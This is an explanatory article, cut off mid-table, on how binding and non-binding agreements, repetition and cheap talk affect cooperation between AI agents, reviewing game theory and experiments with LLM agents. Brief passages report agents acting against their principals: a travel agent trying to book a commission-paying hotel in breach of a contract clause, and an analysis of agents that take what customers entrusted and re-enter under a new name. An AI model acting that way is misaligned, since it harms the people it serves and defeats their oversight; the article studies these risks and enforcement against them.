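# Binding and non-binding agreements among AI agents: enforcement and welfare in one-shot and repeated games

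## Games, welfare and three ways to coordinate

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf and acts with some independence, for example by sending messages, buying services or booking travel. In an LLM agent, a large language model chooses the messages and actions. Two agents that work for different owners have different goals, but both owners may gain if the agents cooperate by trading, pooling data or splitting a job that neither could finish alone. Each agent can act on its own judgement of what the other will do, or the two can make an agreement. A non-binding agreement is made in words that nothing enforces. Under a binding agreement, something outside the agents' later choices carries out the terms or penalises a breach. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, describes what each arrangement can achieve among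 agents that pursue their own goals.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude agents bargain on behalf of 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. No human stepped in once the bargaining had begun. The agents negotiated in ordinary language, without a fixed protocol, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The chat channel could not enforce these deals, and the employees exchanged the goods in person afterwards. Unlike deals between agents that meet as strangers, these had backing, because the employees knew one another from the office and their employer had promised that the trades would go ahead.

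### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose agents A and B work for two firms. Each can do the other a favour, such as sharing a cleaned data set, which costs the giver 1 and brings the receiver 2. Each starts with 1, and they choose once, at the same time. A payoff is the number that records how good an outcome is for a player. The four possible outcomes are these, with A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
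|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used for LLM agents. An agent defects when it chooses the selfish action, whether or not it promised anything. It breaches when it acts against an agreement it has made. An agent that promises to cooperate and then withholds the favour does both.

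An action strictly dominates another if it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating; if B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating for A, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, and it gives each agent 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Games with this conflict between individual and joint gain are called social dilemmas.

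Once agents can respond to what has already happened, Nash equilibrium is too permissive, because it allows threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose the game has a second stage in which each agent, after seeing the outcome, can give up 1 unit of its own payoff to cut the other's by 2. If both agents plan to cooperate and to punish a partner that defects, defecting would bring A only 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it gets by cooperating, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But after an actual defection, the punisher would lose 1 and gain nothing, since the game ends there. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such plans by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every decision point onward, including points that play never reaches. In the two-stage game, only mutual defection without punishment meets this requirement. The stricter requirement matters for agreements because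 they consist largely of statements about what an agent will do later.

The dilemma depends on the payoffs including everything the agents care about. An agent that gave enough weight to its partner's payoff would be playing a different game. Tewolde and colleagues therefore instruct each model to maximise its own points. Outside the laboratory, there is also a gap between what an agent pursues and what its owner wants. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to the first market, had Claude agents trade books on behalf of employees after a chat of about five minutes. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with about half for a random ranking. Anthropic attributed the market's shortfall mostly to this missing information and much less to how the agents traded. The gains that agents calculate from their own payoffs may therefore differ a good deal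 from what their owners receive.

### Welfare and Pareto improvements

Welfare, unless a study defines it otherwise, is the sum of the players' payoffs. In the base game it is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does. Normalised welfare rescales the sum so that 0 stands for everyone defecting and 1 for everyone cooperating:

normalised welfare = (welfare − 2) / (4 − 2)

One-sided cooperation scores 0.5. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a plain account of the CoopEval project, reports results on this scale because the rescaling lets researchers compare games whose payoffs differ in size. The same method can be applied to a single agent's payoff. A lone defector then scores 2 and its partner −1, so one model's average can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

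A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is one, since both agents go from 1 to 2. Moving from mutual defection to one-sided cooperation raises welfare from 2 to 3 but is not a Pareto improvement, because the cooperating agent drops from 1 to 0 while its partner gets 3. The cooperating agent's owner has no reason to accept that loss just because the total rose. The Pareto criterion also doesn't settle how to divide a gain. In parallel runs of Project Deal, the same buyer's agent agreed to pay the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented the seller, and $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. If payoffs are counted in dollars, welfare is the same in both runs, and the higher price only moves $27 from the buyer to the seller.

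Some studies use other scales, and their scores need careful interpretation. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a test in which two agents cross a board of coloured squares. Each square costs a chip of its colour, and each agent lacks the other's colour, so they may need to trade. An agent that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left; otherwise it earns nothing. The researchers divide the joint score by the maximum of 140. On boards where only one agent can finish unaided, their formula for play without interaction gives that agent 70 points and the other 0, so a score of 0.5 on these boards may involve no cooperation. They also record whether both agents earn more than they would have alone. This test is slightly stricter than Pareto improvement, which requires only that at least one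 agent gains and neither loses.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if an outcome is a Pareto improvement that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, agents can reach its payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under each of several additions to the game: enough repeated play, sufficiently detailed records of past conduct, a mediator that acts for those who delegate to it, or a contract with side payments. Mutual cooperation in the base game is one such outcome. However, in the social dilemmas they study, it is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium after each addition for everyone to defect throughout and reject any contract on offer. Experiments are needed to show whether actual agents find the better equilibrium.

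### Three arrangements

| | Independent action | Unenforced agreement | Enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agents choose** | An action, based on what each expects of the other | Messages or terms, then an action that the terms leave free | Terms, or whether to accept them; then actions that the terms restrict or make costly |
| **What follows a breach** | There is no agreement to breach; a partner can answer defection only in later rounds | Only what the parties or future partners choose to do, such as withdrawing cooperation | An outside person, program or institution blocks the act, performs the promised one or imposes a penalty |
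| **What someone must observe** | Nothing in a single game; past actions in a repeated one | The messages, and past conduct if anyone is to respond to a breach | The enforcer must detect the breach, or control the act itself |
| **What the enforcer must be like** | No enforcer | No enforcer | It applies the agreed terms correctly and reliably, favours neither side, and leaves no way round it |

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes the most basic form of independent action, in which agents across the open internet gather information, post content and negotiate for their users with no shared protocol or norms and no way to resolve disputes. Such agents may still cooperate if they expect to meet again, but in a single round of the base game they have no selfish reason to.

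Messages that are free to send and bind no one are cheap talk, and they leave all four cells of the payoff table unchanged. Even after A and B promise to cooperate, A still gets 1 more by defecting, whatever B does. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, formally describe an unenforced contract as a signal on which players can condition their later actions. They also interpret it as a constraint, a set of joint behaviours that count as compliance, because otherwise one could not tell a kept contract from a broken one. Yet complying may not be in an agent's own interest without repetition, reputation or a third party to make it so. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party wants to keep it when it expects the others to keep it. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the only self-enforcing agreement is the useless agreement that both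 will defect.

An enforcer can change the payoffs. Defecting earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, so if both agents accept a fine larger than 1 for defection, cooperation becomes the dominant action and nobody pays the fine. This assumes that the enforcer sees every breach. If it catches one in four, the fine must exceed 4 to have the same effect on an agent that maximises its expected payoff. An enforcer that mistakes cooperation for defection weakens the incentive further, because cooperating agents then pay fines too.

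The alternative is to prevent breaches. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent can reach the outside world only through a program called the Airlock. With each request to use a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the contract's clauses will still hold, and the Airlock runs the request only if the proof is valid. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission, but it cannot prove that the booking meets the rating clause. The Airlock therefore blocks the booking, without the family having to work out the agent's motives.

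This removes the need to trust the other party's agent, but the parties must instead rely on the proof checker, the Airlock's software, and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world. They must also have written down what they meant, because the Airlock will enforce a clause even if it is badly chosen.

### The form of an agreement and its enforcement

How formally an agreement is written does not determine whether it is binding, as three versions of the game in CT-Bench show. In one version, agents make structured deals to pay for a set number of each other's moves, and a deal stays open until they have used those moves up. These deals are not binding, because an agent can still withhold the chip when its partner needs it. In another version, agents negotiate in ordinary conversation. At each turn, a language model acting as judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether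 the agreement covers the move in question. If it does, the chip changes hands automatically, so the agreement binds both agents as the judge understands it. A third version turns the agreement into a small data file that a program executes, and an agent that cannot deliver a promised chip receives a score of 0.

The test by Sajja and colleagues also separates describing an agreement precisely from enforcing it. Agents negotiate a supplier contract in natural language, and the researchers translate it into formal, machine-readable constraints. The researchers use these constraints to measure compliance, but the agents remain free to break the contract.

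Mixed forms are also possible. The travel contract is in a formal language, but no formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties appoint a particular model with a particular prompt as an expert and agree in advance to treat its verdict as the truth. The distinction between form and enforcement matters when interpreting experiments, because a comparison of spoken promises with self-executing code changes both, and any difference in cooperation could come from either.

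### Why agents may lack a reputation to lose

People often keep promises that no court enforces because their reputation follows them if they break one. In Project Deal, one participant asked his agent to bargain in a friendly way because it would be dealing with his coworkers and he wanted them to think he was nice. The agent was acting on his behalf, so the reputation at stake was his rather than the agent's.

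Software separated from a known owner is in a different position. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and terminate agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity depends on. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds that a program can be forked, leaving two agents with the same history, and that there is no legal entity to hold liable. Ciliberto and colleagues qualify the legal point. The law does not generally recognise an agent as a person that must answer for a breach, but the people or companies behind it may remain liable, which helps the injured party only if it can find them.

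Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the resulting incentive. An agent with a good record attracts business, and it can either keep serving customers honestly or take what they have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. Cheating is profitable when the immediate gain exceeds the drop in the agent's future income plus the direct cost of getting back into business. In the base game, a breach gains the agent 1 immediately, but a partner that remembers it can defect in every later round, reducing the agent's payoff by 1 each time. If the agent can return under a new name and be trusted as before, it loses only the cost of the new name.

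Reputation can still sustain honest conduct among AI agents without legal enforcement where re-entry is expensive and a record takes long to rebuild. A deposit that a cheating agent forfeits also helps, though Gatta and colleagues note that it makes honest operation more expensive. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses a more direct remedy, which is to tie each agent to an identified user so that existing laws can apply to its dealings. This link must withstand tampering, because identity information attached to an agent's output as metadata can be stripped off.

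## Acting independently in one-shot and repeated games

Because defecting strictly dominates cooperating in the base game, two selfish agents that play it once and never meet again both defect.

This argument takes the partner's choice as given. That may not hold for two copies of one model with the same prompt, because whatever leads one to defect will probably lead the other to defect too. If an agent is certain that its partner will match its choice, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain possible, and mutual cooperation has the higher payoff. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a correlation is a reason to cooperate, since neither choice causes the other. LLM agents seem to act on it. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated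 as much with a stranger as with a correlated copy of themselves when they inferred that the stranger's policy was correlated with their own. Cooperation between copies is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat a different model.

### How repetition sustains cooperation

Now suppose that after each round the agents meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or five when δ = 0.8, and neither agent knows which round will be the last. Each agent can base its actions on what its partner did in earlier rounds, so an agent that defects may lose more in later rounds than it gains in the current one.

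The easiest strategy of this sort to analyse is grim trigger. An agent using it cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating as long as both agents have done so, but after a single defection by either one it defects for good. If B uses grim trigger, A can expect these totals:

always cooperating: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

defecting now and from then on: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

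A has no reason to defect if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns this condition into 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, which gives

δ ≥ (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2.

The top of the fraction is A's immediate gain from defecting. The bottom is the gap between the tempting payoff of 3 and the punishment payoff of 1. A larger temptation raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment lowers it. Postponing the defection doesn't help A, because it faces the same comparison in every later round. At δ = 0.8 the two streams look like this:

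| Round | Chance that it happens | Expected payoff from always cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| All later rounds | | 5.12 | 2.56 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **7** |

The threat is also credible, unlike the punishment in the two-stage game described earlier, which lowers the punisher's own payoff. Once each agent expects the other to defect forever, defecting is its best reply in every round. Two grim-trigger strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2, without any promise, contract or judge.

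### The folk theorem

The folk theorem is a much more general result that covers other strategies and other games. Call the lowest average payoff that the other players can force on an agent, when it responds as well as it can, the agent's floor. In the base game this floor is 1, because an agent can always defect. Suppose some pattern of play gives every player an average payoff above its floor. The theorem states that if the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those average payoffs. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published a proof. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibrium. With three or more players, their version needs an extra condition so that the others can punish each player separately.

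Players are patient here if δ is close enough to 1 that future losses outweigh an immediate gain. The standard version also assumes that the game has no known last round and that every player sees what the others did.

The theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the base game, constant defection is an equilibrium at every δ, since no agent gains by cooperating alone. Unequal arrangements can also be equilibria. Suppose B always cooperates, while A cooperates in 60% of rounds and defects in the other 40%, on a schedule both know. A averages 2.4 and B only 1.2, but B may accept this if refusing means that both defect from then on. Normalised welfare is 0.8, and A gets most of the gain. Without communication, the agents have no obvious way to settle on one of these equilibria.

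Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at δ = 0.8. Payoffs were 30 each for mutual cooperation, 17 each for mutual defection, and 37 for a lone defector, whose partner got 0. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35. Yet people who could not talk to the model cooperated in only 49% of rounds, even though the model cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games.

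### Known endings and mistaken punishments

If both agents know that they will play exactly ten rounds, the last round is a one-shot game, and both should defect in it. Nothing they do in round nine can then change round ten, so they should defect in round nine as well, and so on back to round one. This reasoning, called backward induction, rules out cooperation in the base game for any known number of rounds. It requires each agent to expect the other to reason the same way. An agent whose partner will cooperate until someone defects does better to defect only in the last round.

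Errors in observation cause a different problem. Suppose that both agents use grim trigger, and that in each round of mutual cooperation there is a 10% chance that both receive a false report of a defection. At δ = 0.8, each can expect about 8.6, compared with 10 from unbroken cooperation. At δ = 0.99, each can expect about 109, compared with 200 from unbroken cooperation and 100 from constant defection. Normalised welfare therefore falls from 0.71 to 0.09 as the relationship gets longer. Greater patience makes the threat of punishment more effective, but it also gives more weight to the rounds after a false report, when both agents defect.

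More forgiving strategies limit this damage. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous action, so it resumes cooperation as soon as the partner does. But if one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by mistake, they keep punishing each other in turn. Generous tit-for-tat breaks such cycles by sometimes ignoring a defection. The version used in the tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) does so 10% of the time. Forgiveness also weakens the punishment for deliberate defection, so an agent that forgives too often no longer deters it. Theorists have extended the folk theorem to games in which all players see the same noisy signals, provided the signals are informative enough about who defected. Extending it is harder when each player sees a different signal.

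### Forgiveness and renegotiation

Grim trigger has a weakness even when observation is perfect. After a defection at δ = 0.8, each agent can expect a total of 5 from the punishment phase but would get 10 if both resumed cooperation, so both would gain by agreeing to ignore the defection. If A foresees this, it can defect once for 3 and then return to cooperation, for a total of 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, which is more than the 10 it would get by cooperating throughout. The threat of punishment then no longer deters A. Subgame-perfect equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that no player can gain by changing its plan alone, and here both gain by changing their plans together.

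A better punishment leaves the injured agent with no wish to cancel it. Suppose that after A defects, A must cooperate for one round while B defects, and then both return to cooperation. If A refuses, the penalty round starts again. At δ = 0.8:

- B expects 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 from the start of the penalty round, more than the 10 it would get by forgiving A at once.
- A expects 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it accepts the penalty, and 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4 if it puts the penalty off by a round.
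- Over the whole sequence, A's defection brings it 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4, less than the 10 from cooperating throughout.

This plan works for any δ of at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Economists call such a plan renegotiation-proof because the agents would never both prefer to switch to another part of it. It requires more of the agents than grim trigger does, since they must agree on who defected and when the debt is paid.

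### LLM agents in groups

In a public goods game, each agent decides how much to contribute to a common project. The project multiplies the contributions and divides the result equally among all agents, including those that contributed nothing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran 15 rounds with seven LLM agents, each of which received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. The multiplier was 1.6, so when all seven agents shared one project, each contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to its contributor.

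Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning contributed more than reasoning models. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and contributed 5 or fewer in 69% of cases. GPT-4o's agents earned 48.1 tokens a round and o1-mini's earned 39.8. Full cooperation yields 52 and universal free-riding yields 40.

This is limited evidence that reasoning itself harms cooperation. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed an average of 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting and 12.6 at its high setting, although the high setting had only one run. The prompts gave the agents no goal, so o1-mini may have free-ridden because it assumed it should maximise its own tokens. The agents also had access to an institution, since in each round they could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another.

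Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, directly varied the incentive to cooperate. Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. An equal share of the target costs 20, so reaching it raises expected welfare only when this probability exceeds one half. Above that point, the game differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma because when the pool is exactly on target, an agent that pays less puts its own savings at risk. An equal split is then an equilibrium even without later punishment, but so is everyone contributing nothing.

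Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, which could only lower their own payoff and helped nobody. Huynh and colleagues then used more neutral wording and told the agents that only their own final cash mattered. The table gives the average contribution per agent, with the amount that would maximise group welfare in the last row:

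| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, cash goal | 10% risk, cash goal | 90% risk, cash goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini contributed their full share at 10% risk, but not contributions at zero risk. Under the original prompt, which stated no goal, each of the three models contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk, although all three mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked them separately which choice would earn more.

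Group size makes cooperation harder still. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for 20-round games and turn them into code. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The games were a public goods game, a simpler collective-risk game and a shared resource that overuse destroys. Agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. They scaled welfare from 0 for the lowest total the game allows to 1 for the highest:

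| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Collective risk | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Shared resource | 0.91 | 0.15 |

In the public goods game, part of this drop comes from the payoffs. An agent that contributes loses 0.5 on balance in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. But if the game had no fixed end, grim trigger could sustain cooperation at a δ of 0.33 in the smaller group and only 0.49 in the larger one. Patient agents could therefore sustain cooperation in a group of 64 in principle, but they would have difficulty reaching it. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups fare better because some consist entirely of cooperative strategies and do well enough for other users to copy them. A group of 64 randomly chosen agents is much less likely to consist entirely of cooperative strategies.

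### Responses to the horizon

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to δ in the two-player game. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, and worked out its strategy from the answers. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got 0, so the grim-trigger threshold is again 1/2. When δ was not mentioned, four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50.

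The researchers then set δ at 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did not change their strategies. As δ fell, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner or after mutual defection. These shifts match the direction theory predicts, but neither model's strategy was a Nash equilibrium at any of the four values. Llama's strategy was an equilibrium at all four, even though it did not respond to δ, because it played grim trigger and δ stayed high enough for grim trigger to be an equilibrium.

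A δ below the threshold gives a clearer test, and Payne and Alloui-Cros included one. They put LLM agents into tournaments with ten fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, using the same payoffs as Pal and colleagues. After each phase, strategies with higher scores gained copies. The two newer models cooperated at these rates:

| Continuation probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
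| 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

At δ = 0.25, no threat can make constant mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than before and disappeared from the population by the third phase. The researchers ran each tournament only once. By the end of the last one, Gemini played only against copies of itself and a strategy that opens with defection, so some of its defection may have been a response to those opponents.

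Other evidence on δ is also mixed. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports that most models, especially the reasoning models, cooperated more in a game of costly favours when future payoffs counted for more, although these agents could also gossip about one another. Anwar and Georgalos describe earlier work by Kasberger and colleagues, in which the same factors, including δ, governed cooperation among people and among Q-learning programs, which learn the value of each action from experience. Two GPT-3.5 agents in the same game, however, cooperated at high rates that hardly varied with δ.

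Knowing which round was last had little effect on most of the models that Pal and colleagues tested. When told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, four of the five models cooperated in every round against every partner. The fifth, GPT-5, defected in the tenth round of every game but never earlier. Defecting in the last round earns a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so the other four gave up a certain gain. No model extended this reasoning to defect in round nine as well.

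### Responses to the partner

Most models do react when a partner defects. In Pal's first experiment, four of the five models always defected after a round in which the partner had exploited them, while Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 such trials. Claude used a strategy called Forgiver, which defects after being exploited and cooperates otherwise, even after mutual defection. A partner that always defects against Forgiver scores 5 points and 1 point in alternating rounds. The average of 3 equals the reward for mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so constant defection scores higher whenever the game might end. At δ = 0.5, a constant defector can expect 7.3 points, while a cooperator can expect 6. Forgiver nevertheless won 12 of 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies.

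An agent's instructions can affect its behavior more than its partner does. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always. In a long game, two such agents are in an equilibrium, but it is the worst one for both, since each earns 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that strategies by newer models also depended on instructions. Claude 4.6's strategies always cooperated with one another under neutral instructions and never under aggressive ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate fell less, from almost 100% to 41%.

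Tit-for-tat best describes GPT-5.2's play in the game with people. It almost never defected first when there was no chat, but once a person had defected, it punished for longer than people did. The longer punishment protects it from exploitation but also lowers both players' payoffs after a mistaken defection.

Models responded to their partners but usually did not choose the best reply. Huynh and colleagues placed each model beside five scripted partners that followed a fixed rule. Play was exactly optimal in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best reply was the equal share that most models tend to contribute anyway. When partners always contributed the same amount, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while the level of risk and its interaction with partner type together explained at most 5%.

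Fixed habits can also fail when different models are grouped together. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, because each agent contributed exactly 2 units in almost every round. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When one Qwen agent replaced one of the six Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

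## Promises before a single game

Agents that meet only once cannot punish each other later, but they may be able to talk before they act. In the base Prisoner's Dilemma, talking should make no difference to two selfish agents, because a promise can only change what each agent expects the other to do, and each does best by defecting whatever it expects.

In many other games, the best action depends on what the partner will do, and talking first can help a great deal. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe two colleagues who want to have dinner together but have not agreed where. Meeting at any of three good restaurants is worth 3 to each, meeting at a worse one by the station is worth 1 to each, and eating apart is worth nothing or less. Meeting at any of the four places is a Nash equilibrium, because each wants to go wherever the other is going. If they can't talk, they may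 both go to the station restaurant because it is the obvious place to meet. If one of them names a good restaurant, the other has every reason to go there.

### When a message is credible

Farrell and Rabin use two tests of whether a listener should believe a statement of intent. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two people want to meet for dinner, naming a restaurant passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both, because the speaker would defect even if the listener believed the promise, and wants the listener to cooperate whatever the speaker intends to do.

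Even a credible message works only if the listener takes it in its usual sense. There is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker therefore has no reason to make them informative. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling implausible between speakers who share a language and have no motive to deceive each other.

Talk is less effective when the agents prefer different equilibria. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. Each firm wants to be the one that enters, but both lose if both enter. He showed that cheap talk can help the firms coordinate partially, but not completely if their interests conflict even slightly. If both firms announce "I will enter", each statement is credible on its own, but together they don't settle which firm will enter.

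### Aumann's objection

The stag hunt lies between these cases. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching rabbits, which is safe:

| | B hunts stag | B plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A plays safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to play safe. Both players prefer the first, but hunting is risky. If A thinks B will hunt with probability p, A expects 9p from hunting and 8p + 7(1 − p) from playing safe, so hunting is at least as good only if p is 7/8 or more.

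In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to hunt would not create that much confidence. The promise is self-committing, because if B believes it, A gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. But it is not self-signalling. A wants B to hunt even if A intends to play safe, because A then gets 8 instead of 7. A would therefore make the same promise whatever it intended, so B learns nothing from hearing it. If B thought beforehand that A was as likely to hunt as not, it should still think so afterwards and play safe.

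Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt is not self-enforcing, using the term more strictly than this reference does. Each hunter wants to keep the agreement if it expects the other to, but he thought that making the agreement gives neither a reason to expect that.

Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good deal in getting both players to hunt. Farrell had earlier suggested that the order of decisions matters. If A has already decided to play safe before it speaks, Aumann's objection is compelling. If A speaks first and then decides, the objection is less clearly right, because A does better to keep its promise if it expects B to believe it. A then has reason to lie only if it doubts that B will believe it.

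In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) tested this idea with students in Barcelona, who played three versions of the game with a new, anonymous partner each round. Without messages, both players hunted in 19% of cases. When one player sent a written statement of intent and then chose an action, both hunted in 86% of cases. When the sender chose an action before writing the message, and the receiver knew this, players hunted only 52% of the time after a promise to hunt. The payoffs were the same whichever came first, so the receivers' trust seems to have depended on whether the promise could still influence the sender's choice.

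*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), a study in Manchester, gave Aumann more support. It compared a game like his with one in which the safe action pays the same whatever the partner does, so a player who intends to play safe has no motive to mislead. Both players announced their intentions at the same time. When both had announced the risky action, more than 96% of choices matched the announcement in the game without a motive to mislead, but fewer than 50% did in Aumann's type of game. Talk raised the share of pairs that reached the better equilibrium from 2% to 70% in the game without that motive, and from 5.5% to 18.5% in Aumann's type.

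In one of Charness's three versions, as in Clark's game of Aumann's type, a player must be at least 7/8 confident that the other will hunt for hunting to be worth the risk, so the size of the risk does not explain why their results differ. The experiments also differed in whether one player or both sent messages. In both, though, messages increased hunting in games where Aumann's argument implies they should have no effect.

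### Aversion to breaking a promise

The argument that promises are useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma assumes that breaking a promise does not itself lower an agent's payoff. If an agent instead treats a broken promise as a loss of c, then after it promises to cooperate, defecting brings it 3 − c against a cooperator and 1 − c against a defector, while cooperating brings 2 and 0. If c is more than 1, keeping the promise becomes the dominant action, as it would under a fine of c.

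People often behave as if they had such an aversion. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less than game theory suggests they should, and that experimental subjects playing the Prisoner's Dilemma for moderate stakes tend to want to cooperate if the other player does, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game. Charness cites an earlier experiment by Isaac and Walker in which communication was very effective in a public goods game, although contributing was against each player's own interest. But in Charness's own Prisoner's Dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, and 90% of all choices were defections. His subjects exchanged a single line on a form with an anonymous stranger, which may create less obligation than a conversation.

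### Promises assigned to LLM agents

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, examined whether LLM agents act on promises in six one-shot games. Their main experiment used groups of three, four and five:

| Game | Rules |
|---|---|
| **Public Goods** | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens; the pool grows by half and everyone shares it equally |
| **Diner's Dilemma** | Order a cheap or an expensive dish; everyone splits the bill equally |
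| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | Volunteering pays 0; not volunteering pays 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| **El Farol Bar** | Going out pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | Catch 0 to 5 fish; if the total exceeds three per agent, everyone gets nothing |
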